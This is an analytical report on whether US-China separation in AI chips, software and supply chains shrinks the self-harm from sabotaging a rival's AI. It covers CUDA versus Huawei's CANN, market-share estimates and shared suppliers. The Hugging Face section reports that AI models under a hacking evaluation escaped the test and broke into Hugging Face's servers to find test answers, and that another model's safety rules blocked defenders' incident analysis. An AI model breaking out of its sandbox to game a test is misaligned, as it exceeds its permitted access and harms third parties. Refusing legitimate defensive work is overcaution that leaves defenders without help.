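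Another possible explanation is that a Chinese company, 21Vianet, operates Microsoft's cloud services in China separately from the global ones, which a security expert told the BBC had insulated the country. This separation may have helped with cloud services, but the faulty update went to individual computers that ran CrowdStrike's program. Hotel check-ins might have failed because of servers abroad, but office workers in China posted photographs of their own crashed screens. The different choice of security software explains both why China was mostly unaffected and why some computers there still crashed. Several people who know the Chinese market gave the same reason, although none published a count of CrowdStrike's Chinese customers.

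WannaCry exploited a flaw in Windows itself in 2017, and China had half the infected addresses. China escaped the 2024 failure, which came from a program that runs on top of Windows. Other changes in those seven years may also explain the difference, including how regularly organizations updated their computers. But the comparison suggests that v, the share of computers running the vulnerable product, can be close to zero even when two countries have nearly everything else in common.

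If Chinese operators had deliberately sent the faulty update, the direct damage in mainland China would have been just as small. An American saboteur could likewise target a security product from Tencent or 360, two of the Chinese companies that supply the local market. So for this kind of attack, much of the direct blowback had disappeared before anyone built a separate AI stack. The attacker's country would still lose indirectly when customers and suppliers abroad couldn't work, which is the loss Nye had in mind when he wrote about a national blackout.

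In 2022 CyberTalk, a website run by a security vendor, made much the same argument about separate national networks as Reinhold later did. CrowdStrike's accident supports the idea that separate products protect their users, but not the prediction that attacks become more likely, because no government had to decide whether to attack. In China, the accident strengthened the case for separation. *Global tech outage raises security alert* (Shao, 2024) quoted experts who took it as a reason to develop independent technology. Shares in several Chinese security companies rose by their daily limit of 10 percent on the next trading day, according to *Chinese Cybersecurity Stocks Soar After Global IT Outage* (Chen, Lv and Liu, 2024).

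### Nvidia's and Huawei's software

AI software is split more sharply in the layers closest to the chip than in those above. Every accelerator needs software that turns a programmer's instructions into operations on that chip. Nvidia's is CUDA, which works only with Nvidia's own chips and has kept developers tied to them for nearly two decades. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). Unlike CUDA, it is open source, so anyone may read and modify it. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes a complete alternative made up of CANN, MindSpore, which is Huawei's framework for building models, and openEuler, its version of the Linux operating system.

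The table compares the software for the two kinds of chip. A compiler translates programs for the chip, and inference software runs a finished model for its users.

| Layer | Nvidia chips | Huawei Ascend chips | What both use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Linux | openEuler | Linux |
| Chip platform | CUDA | CANN | Little or nothing |
| Compiler tools | Triton, MLIR | Triton-Ascend, AscendNPU IR | Triton, MLIR |
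| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, or MindSpore | PyTorch |
| Inference | vLLM, DeepInfer | vLLM-Ascend, DeepInfer | vLLM, DeepInfer |
| Repositories | GitHub, Hugging Face | GitHub, Hugging Face | Both |

Huawei has made CANN resemble CUDA. Wccftech reports that a new version lets programmers organize their calculations in much the same way, and that this is partly why Chinese technology firms plan to buy more of Huawei's latest chip. The resemblance doesn't by itself create blowback, because Huawei's engineers copied the way programmers write for Nvidia's chips but had to write the underlying code themselves. A flaw in CUDA's code is therefore unlikely to exist in CANN, and an attack that exploits it should not affect an Ascend chip.

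Chinese companies are becoming more involved in the shared code above the chip platform. Many AI developers build and train models with PyTorch, a framework that began at Meta. In September 2026 the cloud company Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon joined the foundation that oversees PyTorch, each with a seat on its governing board. Huawei had joined in 2023. Over 250 organizations in China contribute to the foundation's projects, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). American and Chinese companies that install these programs therefore run code written by engineers from both countries.

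Chinese companies keep using this shared software deliberately. Huawei wants PyTorch to work equally well on any accelerator, because developers who can keep their programs are more willing to give up Nvidia's chips. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is also making that switch easier. Uko (2026), in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, reported that the two companies released open-source programming tools in October 2026 that reduce the need for CUDA. On December 1, DeepSeek published its own inference software, DeepInfer, on the American code repository GitHub. DeepInfer supports both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, as Chu (2026) notes in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. So China's separation from American hardware depends partly on software that the two countries share.

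A harmful change to a shared program might not reach both countries at the same time. Ascend users need an adapter to run PyTorch, and its developers have to add support for new PyTorch versions, as the release notes for Ascend's *torch-npu 2.14.0* show. Cambricon maintains a fork of vLLM, a separate copy that its engineers modify for their chips. The fork keeps any flaws that vLLM had when they copied it, but a malicious change made to vLLM later doesn't enter the fork until they merge it. A bad update could therefore harm American users before Chinese users install it, or engineers in one country could notice the fault in time to warn the other.

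The split between CUDA and CANN also gives an attacker a way to target one country's machines. If Chinese data centers run mostly on Ascend chips and American ones on Nvidia's, malicious code in a program they share could act on only one kind of chip, much as Stuxnet acted only on certain controllers. While both countries relied on Nvidia, an attacker could not use the chip to tell whose machine it was in. Separate chips can therefore reduce blowback even when the software is completely shared, an effect that a list of common programs would not show.

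Attackers can only partly confine damage to one country by targeting its chips. Companies outside China use some Ascend chips, and Chinese companies still use many of Nvidia's. Once engineers discovered the attack code, they would publish a fix that protected everyone, and other attackers could adapt the idea to Nvidia's chips. It is also difficult to protect only one side beforehand when the software is open source, because the fix would be public too.

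### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company, runs one of the main websites where developers publish and download this code, the models that run on it, and datasets. DeepSeek and many Western developers have posted models there. In July 2026, models that the American company OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they were looking for answers to the test and stayed from July 9 to 13. No state was involved, but a state's hackers might have wanted the same access.

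The intruders reached internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. The company found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset, and confirmed that its published software packages were clean, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The SANS Institute recounts that it nevertheless rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. Dubach makes a fair point in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruders may have been able to alter a package even though nobody distributed an altered one.

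A saboteur with that ability could replace a popular model or program with a corrupted copy. Everyone who downloaded it afterward would be exposed, whatever their country, while those who kept using an earlier copy would not. The saboteur could also use stolen credentials to get into accounts elsewhere, which is why Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens. If the saboteur only shut the site down, developers in both countries would lose a place to publish and download, but programs already on their machines would keep running. Corrupting shared files is therefore the method most likely to cause blowback, unless the saboteur chooses files that mainly the other side uses. For example, a new version of the PyTorch adapter for Ascend chips would have few American users.

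Hugging Face's recovery also depended on a Chinese model. The company first tried to analyze the attack with models from the American company Anthropic, but their safety rules blocked much of the work. Its engineers then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they could run on their own machines. If an American attack made Chinese developers stop publishing such models, American defenders would not get newer versions.

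### Cryptography as a shared layer

Data centers, code repositories and software updates all rely on cryptography to keep information secret and to prove who sent it. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, says that the companies' unreleased models found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the statement doesn't show how far the weaknesses affect China, or whether they affect both countries equally.

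Two countries' cryptographic systems can share a weakness even if they have no code in common. China has its own cryptographic standards, but its SM2 standard for digital signatures uses elliptic curves, as do many Western systems. A general method for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would threaten both the Chinese and Western systems, though a weakness specific to one algorithm might not.

A government could use such a weakness to secretly read a rival's messages or forge the signature on a rival's software update without affecting its own systems. But a rival that worked out the method could use it against the attacker, as North Korea and Russia did with EternalBlue. A country can reduce this danger by changing its own cryptography first. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies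 plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. A country that finished switching before its rival would have much less to fear from using the weakness, even if the two had shared the old algorithms for decades.

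## How far AI chip supply has separated

American and Chinese developers still share much of their software, but they buy fewer of the same chips than before. Jensen Huang, a founder of Nvidia, has said that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before American export controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). It had 34 percent in the first half of 2026 and now leaves Chinese data centers out of its sales forecasts. Market share doesn't measure how much potential blowback disappeared with those sales, because that depends on what an attack would have put at risk.

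### How both governments split the market

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licenses to sell AI chips to China if they combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's best chips at the time, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations just as fast but had slower links. In October 2023, the United States removed link speed from its criteria, so the restrictions covered these chips too. Nvidia then made the H20, which has roughly a seventh of the calculation speed of the H200, a chip for other markets, but over four-fifths of its memory speed. This made the H20 suitable for running trained models, which depends heavily on memory speed.

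In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20 as well. The decision forced Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and blocked another $2.5 billion of sales in a single quarter, according to Alpha Spread. The government began granting licenses in July. In August the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and its American rival AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds, as Fortune (2025) reports. But the large orders never came, and H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call attributes this to geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

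In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the far more powerful H200. By then Beijing was encouraging companies to use Chinese chips. It also requires approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow, according to *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026). The first H200s reached China in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that they brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue. ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received about 10,000 each, a tenth of what the US government lets each company buy, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026).

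The market has therefore stayed mostly closed, even though the United States, which first closed it, has partly reversed its policy. An American government would now need Beijing's agreement to restore the trade, whether it wanted to help Nvidia or to give both sides something to lose.

### What the market shares measure

*Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) summarizes the most recent count, from a report by the research firm IDC that Reuters saw. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China from January to June 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

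IDC estimated that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of 4 million cards in 2025, or 55 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Huawei shipped about 812,000 that year and T-Head 265,000, The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports. The brokerage Bernstein, quoted by ABC News, and the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, quoted in Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026), gave lower figures for Nvidia. TrendForce's estimates are for shares of the AI server market.

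| Estimate | Period | American or other foreign chips | Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the controls | Nvidia about 95% | – |
| IDC | 2025 | Nvidia 55%, AMD 4% | 41% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28%, next four 19% |
| Bernstein | 2025 | Nvidia about 40% | Huawei about the same |
| Bernstein | 2026 (forecast) | Nvidia about 8% | Huawei about 50% |
| TrendForce | 2025 | All foreign suppliers 34% | 66% |
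| TrendForce | 2026 (forecast) | All foreign suppliers 21% | 79% |

Huang has campaigned against the controls and has reason to stress how much Nvidia lost, but all the estimates show its share falling, though they disagree widely about how far. IDC estimates that Nvidia alone had 55 percent of the market in 2025, while TrendForce puts all foreign suppliers together at only 34 percent.

The firms' estimates may differ partly because they count different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia sells 100 chips in China and Chinese companies sell 200. Nvidia has a third of the unit sales. If its chips cost $30,000 each and the Chinese ones $10,000, it has 60 percent of the revenue. If its chips are two and a half times as fast, it supplies 56 percent of the new computing power. But if it sells a slowed-down version that is half as fast as the Chinese chips, it supplies only 20 percent.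 Computing power is the relevant measure for an attacker who wants to delay a rival's AI, while revenue is the relevant one for estimating a seller's losses.

*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects Huawei to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. That would be about $10,500 a chip if Huawei keeps shipping at the pace IDC found in the first half. NVIDIA took in $107.6 billion from data centers worldwide in the three months to October 25, 2026, about nine times TrendForce's full-year forecast for Huawei.

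IDC's figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to about 6 million accelerators shipped to China, of which Nvidia supplied 2.9 million, or 48 percent. Nvidia's share of all the accelerators in use there is probably higher, because many chips from earlier years, when it supplied a larger share of China's purchases, are still running.

IDC's count is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold no data center computing products to China in the quarter to April 2026, according to *nvda showcase*, a page based on its quarterly filing, and less than $890 million worth of H200s in the next quarter. Even at $5,000 each, the 678,000 accelerators IDC counted would have brought in about $3.4 billion. Most were therefore probably not new H200s that Nvidia sold directly to China. They may include cheaper graphics cards that Nvidia lists under another heading, older stock from distributors,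 or chips that buyers in other countries passed on.

*英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (箫雨, 2026) reports that IDC does not specify which products make up the 34 percent, or whether they include the B200 and B300, advanced Nvidia chips that American rules keep out of China. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) says the figures exclude both. Its total of 2.008 million accelerators fits the published shares, but the report is an investment firm's digest of the same Reuters story, so its claim about the B200 and B300 deserves little weight. If the total does include many banned chips, China still depends on American supply much more than the licensed sales suggest.

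Smuggled chips are the hardest to count because smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a third country, and Nvidia records the sale there. A count of Nvidia's shipments to China will therefore miss them, though a survey of Chinese data centers might find some. ABC News mentions several recent smuggling cases and quotes an analyst who says demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply. The known cases show that smuggling happens but don't show how much of it there is, because they leave out any that went undetected.

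IDC's figures for China also exclude chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, because those chips never enter China. A Chinese developer can, for example, train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Nvidia's revenue by region might count those chips as Chinese, because the company assigns each sale to the country where the customer has its headquarters. If a Chinese company buys the chips for a Malaysian data center, the revenue is Chinese, but if the developer rents them from a Malaysian company, the revenue is Malaysian. Hart reports that the Commerce Department tightened enforcement in May 2026 against sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, and in November Washington restricted remote access too.

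### Training and running models

Chinese companies have found it easier to replace Nvidia for running models than for training them. Answering a chatbot question takes a small group of chips a few seconds, and if one group fails, another can take over. A training run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and they have to exchange results constantly, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up the rest. Training therefore requires fast links, reliable hardware and software already tested at that scale, and Nvidia has a long lead in all three.

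*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, July 2026) reported that Chinese companies supplied more than half of the country's AI chips, while Nvidia remained dominant in training the most advanced models. Nvidia's dominance is consistent with the technical difficulty and the demand for smuggled chips, but neither gives a percentage. Developers seldom fully disclose the hardware they used for a training run, and one that used smuggled chips would have good reason not to. Hart writes that DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, demonstrated top performance without American chips, but that could refer to the chips that run the model rather than those used to train it.

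DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. According to Hart, it plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a new data center in Inner Mongolia. That would equal 28 percent of the accelerators Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Hart describes the plan as "reported" but also treats it as confirmation that China's build-out has moved from planning to execution, which a plan can't confirm. Hart also puts Ascend production in 2025 at 300,000, far below the 812,000 shipments that IDC counted, perhaps because the smaller number covers only one model. The DeepSeek plan is plausible, since it came as Beijing set a target for national computing capacity in 2030, but it is not firm evidence that DeepSeek has these chips or will get them all.

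Even a finished data center would not show whether DeepSeek can train on Huawei's chips. Huawei designed the 950DT for both training and generating a model's answers, and a popular service could use 160,000 of them for answers alone. A leading model whose developer documented a full training run on Ascend chips would be better evidence. ABC News reports that analysts consider the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, but comparing single chips doesn't show how well thousands of them work together.

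The difference between training and running models affects blowback because a saboteur who wants to delay a rival will mostly aim at training. If Li is right that the leading developers in both countries still train mainly on Nvidia chips, malicious code that attacks any computer with an Ascend chip would spare American companies but also miss much of China's most advanced training. Code that attacks Nvidia chips would reach that training, but could do far more damage in the United States if it escaped. For now, then, differences in chips offer the least protection against accidental spread when the target is training, though an attacker could still confine the code in other ways, as Stuxnet's designers did.

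### What American chip companies would lose

Software can carry damage back to the United States, but chipmakers' losses are financial. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from its latest annual filing, lists revenue from customers headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the page based on its quarterly filing gives a more recent share of revenue. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January.

| Period | Total revenue | From Chinese customers | Share |
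|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| February–April 2026 | $81.6 billion | about $4.6 billion | 5.6% |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved in fiscal 2026, mainly because customers elsewhere bought much more. Revenue from Chinese customers fell by 21 percent, which alone would have reduced the share from 19 percent to about 16. Even without export controls, the AI boom would have reduced China's share unless Chinese spending had grown as fast as spending elsewhere.

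If American operators wrecked a Chinese data center today, Nvidia would lose few of the accelerator sales it expects. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company's outlook included no revenue from computing products for Chinese data centers. Its November 17 revenue forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter also excludes such sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The forecast may be too cautious, but if H200 sales to China matched those in the quarter that ended in July, less than $890 million would be at risk.

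The $4.6 billion in the table came from other products, such as graphics cards for games, networking equipment and perhaps chips for Chinese companies' data centers abroad. An attack on one data center would barely affect these sales unless it turned Chinese customers against American technology in general, for instance because the attackers had used a hidden flaw in Nvidia's chips. Losing all these sales would cost Nvidia about $18 billion a year, roughly 4 percent of its revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

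Nvidia would lose little income from servicing the destroyed machines. It has delivered few H200s under license, and a company with smuggled chips can hardly send them to Nvidia for repair. Nvidia could also lose income from servicing chips sold before the controls, but their owners will replace those first.

Nvidia's shareholders might also lose hope that China will reopen to its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. If investors see a 10 percent chance that it reopens and expect Nvidia to win half of it, their expected gain is $2.5 billion in yearly sales. That is about half a percent of Nvidia's current revenue, so losing it should hardly move the share price. The shares could fall much further if investors feared a war, but that fall would mostly reflect the danger of retaliation, so counting it as blowback too would count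 the same danger twice.

Destroying chips that a customer has already paid for can raise the seller's revenue. Suppose ByteDance paid $30,000 each for its 10,000 H200s and an American attack destroyed them all. Nvidia would keep the $300 million and could earn another $300 million if ByteDance ordered replacements. The US government's limit of 100,000 chips per company would allow that order, but Beijing would also have to approve it. If Beijing refused, ByteDance might buy from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

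Nvidia would also need spare chips, and Kress said that supply would remain a bottleneck at least until fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, any replacement chips it sold to ByteDance would otherwise have gone to another customer, so total revenue would rise only if the extra demand pushed up prices. The shortage also protects Nvidia if ByteDance never orders again, because other customers would buy the chips. Destroyed data centers therefore cost a chipmaker most when it has spare capacity and depends on the victim for future orders. Nvidia has no spare capacity and doesn't depend on Chinese customers for future orders.

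The US government has already accepted large losses in chip sales to slow Chinese AI. Its restriction of the H20 in April 2025 cost Nvidia several billion dollars within months, far more than the company would now lose in a quarter if its H200 sales stopped. Huang's objections may have helped to win the later licenses, so the losses probably counted for something, but they didn't prevent the restriction. Export controls carry much less risk of war than sabotage does. If the government accepted billions in losses for the safer option, a few hundred million is unlikely to deter it from the more dangerous one. Lost chip sales therefore now add almost nothing to S for the United States in the rule for deciding whether to attack.

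### What Chinese chip buyers would lose

A Chinese attack on American data centers would leave the chips already in China running, but it could reduce the supply of new ones, because American companies would want replacements from a manufacturer that already can't meet demand. Amazon's cloud business alone is adding 2 million Nvidia chips by mid-2028, according to Kress. If an attack destroyed 1 percent of that number, Amazon would need as many replacements as ByteDance and Tencent together have reportedly received. Amazon would probably order newer models than the H200, but those need memory from the same few manufacturers as the H200 does.

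By this measure, Chinese buyers have little to lose. The 20,000 H200s known to have reached ByteDance and Tencent equal 1 percent of the accelerators IDC counted in China in the first half of 2026. Companies that buy from Huawei would not lose their supplier, and Huawei might gain customers if Nvidia chips became harder to get. Washington could also cancel the H200 licenses in retaliation if it suspected China of a cyberattack.

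The risk would be much greater if many of the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators came through other countries. Smugglers and middlemen pay market prices, so a rush of American replacement orders would make the chips they buy more expensive or impossible to find. Up to a third of China's new supply might then be exposed. Chinese officials may know the true figure better than outsiders do, but companies have reason to hide smuggled chips from them too, because Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips.

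Whatever the total, the loss would fall mainly on developers who still need Nvidia chips for training. They could keep using the chips they have, but might have to postpone larger training runs or move them to Huawei's Ascend chips sooner than planned. A successful attack could therefore slow China's leading AI companies too, though probably much less than their American rivals. The slowdown would matter less to Beijing if DeepSeek and others learned to train their best models on Ascend chips.

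## Chip factories, memory and parts both sides still need

Huawei and Nvidia compete for Chinese customers, but their supply chains overlap. Both companies' chips come from factories full of foreign machines, and both have used South Korean memory. American data centers contain Chinese parts and metals. An attack on a shared supplier could leave the attacker's own country short of chips, even if that country no longer bought its rival's accelerators.

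An accelerator begins as a design file. A foundry prints the design onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. It then cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. A packaging plant mounts the dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and another company installs the finished accelerators in servers.

| Step | Main suppliers for American AI | Main suppliers for Chinese AI |
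|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML's older models; first advanced Chinese machines due in 2026 |
| Foundry | TSMC | SMIC; TSMC for Nvidia's chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Huawei and older foreign stock; the same three companies for Nvidia's chips |
| Packaging | TSMC | Chinese companies; TSMC for Nvidia's chips |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan) | Huawei, Inspur |
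| Optical links, magnets, batteries | Many Chinese companies | Chinese companies |

### Lithography machines and foundries

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. In these machines, lasers hit tiny droplets of molten tin sixty thousand times a second, and mirrors guide the resulting light onto the chip's blueprint, according to a description quoted in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026). TSMC uses the machines to make nearly all the accelerators in American data centers.

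Export controls stop ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, makes dies for Huawei with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These can't print the finest details in one exposure, so SMIC exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, cites an estimate by Gregory Allen of CSIS that the controls had held SMIC's output of 7-nanometer chips, which are several generations behind TSMC's best, to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month. SMIC had planned for hundreds of thousands. The estimate dates from December 2024, and Huawei has shipped many more accelerators since.

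Some of those accelerators contain dies from TSMC. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but Huawei later obtained Ascend dies from it, apparently through another Chinese company, until TSMC stopped the shipments in 2024. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910C accelerators and found TSMC dies in them, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Allen put the number of TSMC dies Huawei obtained at more than two million. Each 910C holds two, so that would be enough for about a million accelerators, more than Huawei shipped in all of 2025. An attack on TSMC now would not affect any dies Huawei still has in stock.

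China depends far more on foreign chipmaking machines. Chinese companies made about 35 percent of the tools installed in the country's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) puts their share of spending lower, at about 23 percent, presumably because their machines tend to be cheaper. Foreign toolmakers therefore still receive more than three-quarters of the money.

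Lithography is the weakest part of China's chip industry. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts China's share of the world market for lithography machines at 0.2 percent in 2025, compared with 10.2 percent for tools that etch and clean wafers and 9.8 percent for tools that deposit thin layers on them.

China may be closing the gap in lithography faster than analysts expected. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relays a report that a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind China can still buy abroad. The first were due to reach SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT in 2026. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had predicted commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local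 sourcing* (2026) reports that another toolmaker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, says more than 90 percent of the key components in its wafer-printing machines are Chinese.

A first delivery doesn't show that a foundry can run a production line on such machines. Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that YMTC wants 70 percent of its tools to be Chinese but still needs foreign ones to make its advanced flash memory. Yu (2026) suggests in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* that Chinese foundries could catch up in chips before Chinese toolmakers catch up in lithography. China could then make competitive accelerators while still depending on Dutch machines.

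A Chinese attack that stopped production at ASML would hurt both China and the United States. Machines already in use would keep running for a while, but foundries would wait longer for spare parts and new machines. TSMC would have to postpone new factories, and SMIC would lose its main source of lithography equipment. China accounted for 29 percent of ASML's sales in 2023, according to ICLE, so the company would lose a large customer if an attack wrecked China's foundries. That loss would fall on the Netherlands, an American ally, so it would restrain Washington only if Washington cared about Dutch losses.

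### Memory, packaging and servers

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Washington has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024. Huawei used up stock it had bought earlier and announced in 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips would use memory of its own design. Chinese companies still get these makers' memory in every Nvidia accelerator they buy.

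AI data centers have bought so much memory in 2026 that phones and computers have become more expensive. With so little memory to spare, losing one supplier would also hurt people who buy those devices. Suppose Chinese hackers shut down SK Hynix's main factories to slow American AI. If the shutdown lasted a few days, Nvidia could draw on its stocks. If it lasted longer, Samsung and Micron would have to convert production lines from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte, so each gigabyte of SK Hynix's output they replaced would remove about three from the supply for phones and computers.

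Nvidia can pay more for scarce memory than a phone maker can, so much of the loss would fall on companies such as Xiaomi and on the Chinese factories that assemble a large share of the world's phones and computers. China would suffer this blowback even if every Chinese data center used Huawei's chips with Chinese memory. CXMT, which makes ordinary memory, would gain from higher prices, so China as a whole would lose less than its phone industry.

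An attack on China could also disrupt memory production. SK Hynix has factories there and was negotiating with Washington in October 2026 over licenses for their equipment, as Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* reports. Unlike an attack on SMIC's own network, an American cyberattack that cut the power to an industrial zone containing one of these factories would hurt a company that supplies Nvidia.

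Packaging depends nearly as much on Taiwan as chipmaking does, because TSMC packages most American accelerators. In *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, Shilov (2026) calls the company's current expansion, which includes packaging, unprecedented. Chinese companies can package Huawei's chips, but they will probably need foreign equipment for some time. Dohmen and Feldgoise found that Chinese toolmakers lost market share in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools in 2025.

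Server assembly is the easiest step to replace. Several Taiwanese companies build servers for Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States, and one could take over another's orders. An attack on a single assembler would mostly delay deliveries.

### What American data centers take from China

American chipmakers buy about $27 billion of equipment and materials a year. Companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan supply 95 percent of it but make only 68 percent in those regions, according to an industry report summarized in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026). More than 5 percent originates in China, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). That is at least $1.35 billion a year.

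The dollar figure understates the dependence, because a shortage of a cheap material can stop a factory. China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to Ruberry. Rare earths are 17 metals that are hard to separate and refine. Some keep magnets working at high temperatures, which makes them useful in data center hardware. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* puts China's share at roughly 60 percent of the world's mining, more than 90 percent of refining and close to 90 percent of finished magnets. The United States imports at least 71 percent of its rare earths directly from China.

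Chinese companies are also strong in optical modules, which convert electrical signals into light so that accelerators can exchange data through fiber. Innolight, the largest maker, and its Chinese rival Eoptolink sell to American companies. Both have factories in Thailand that could keep working for a time if their Chinese ones stopped. Data centers also need transformers and backup batteries. American operators can buy transformers from several countries, though often after a long wait, but Chinese companies make most of the world's lithium-ion battery cells.

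Very little of this would cause blowback if the United States attacked Chinese AI. Hackers who disabled a DeepSeek data center would not disrupt a rare earth refinery or an optical module factory. Only a much broader attack, such as one on a regional power grid, would accidentally interrupt those exports.

However, Beijing could deliberately stop exporting these materials as retaliation. In 2025 it sharply cut exports of critical minerals in response to American tariffs, according to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House listed a Chinese promise to address the shortages among the results. In the rule for deciding whether to attack, American dependence on Chinese materials therefore mostly increases R, the harm from retaliation, and hardly affects S, the blowback.

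That threat will last for years, since most new mines and refineries outside China will not reach full scale before about 2035. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that self-sufficiency is unrealistic for American chipmakers, but that reserves and second suppliers, tested in advance, could greatly reduce China's leverage. A cutoff could also affect American companies through TSMC, since Taiwan is exposed to the same controls, as Jui describes in *China tightens rare earth controls, exposing hidden vulnerabilities in Taiwan's supply chain* (2026). Farrell warns that everyone becomes less secure when every country tries to exploit such chokepoints.

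### Thompson's argument about Taiwan

The technology analyst Ben Thompson gave the best-known argument that separation makes an attack on chip supply more likely. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, February 2025), he argued that American export controls had weakened one of Taiwan's protections against China.

Thompson argues that export controls have weakened China's reasons to leave Taiwan alone. When Chinese companies also needed TSMC, a war that destroyed its factories would have badly hurt both countries, which gave Beijing a strong reason not to attack. The controls forced Chinese companies to manage with SMIC's chips and more efficient models, so China now has less to lose if TSMC's factories are destroyed. The United States has more to lose because American AI has become completely dependent on Taiwan. Nvidia relies on TSMC, and so do Google, Amazon, Microsoft and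 Meta for the AI chips they design themselves.

Thompson adds that AI may give China a reason to attack sooner. Beijing has been able to wait because its military and industrial position improves every year. If the United States were about to develop AI of great military value and China lacked the chips to do the same, waiting would become more dangerous for China.

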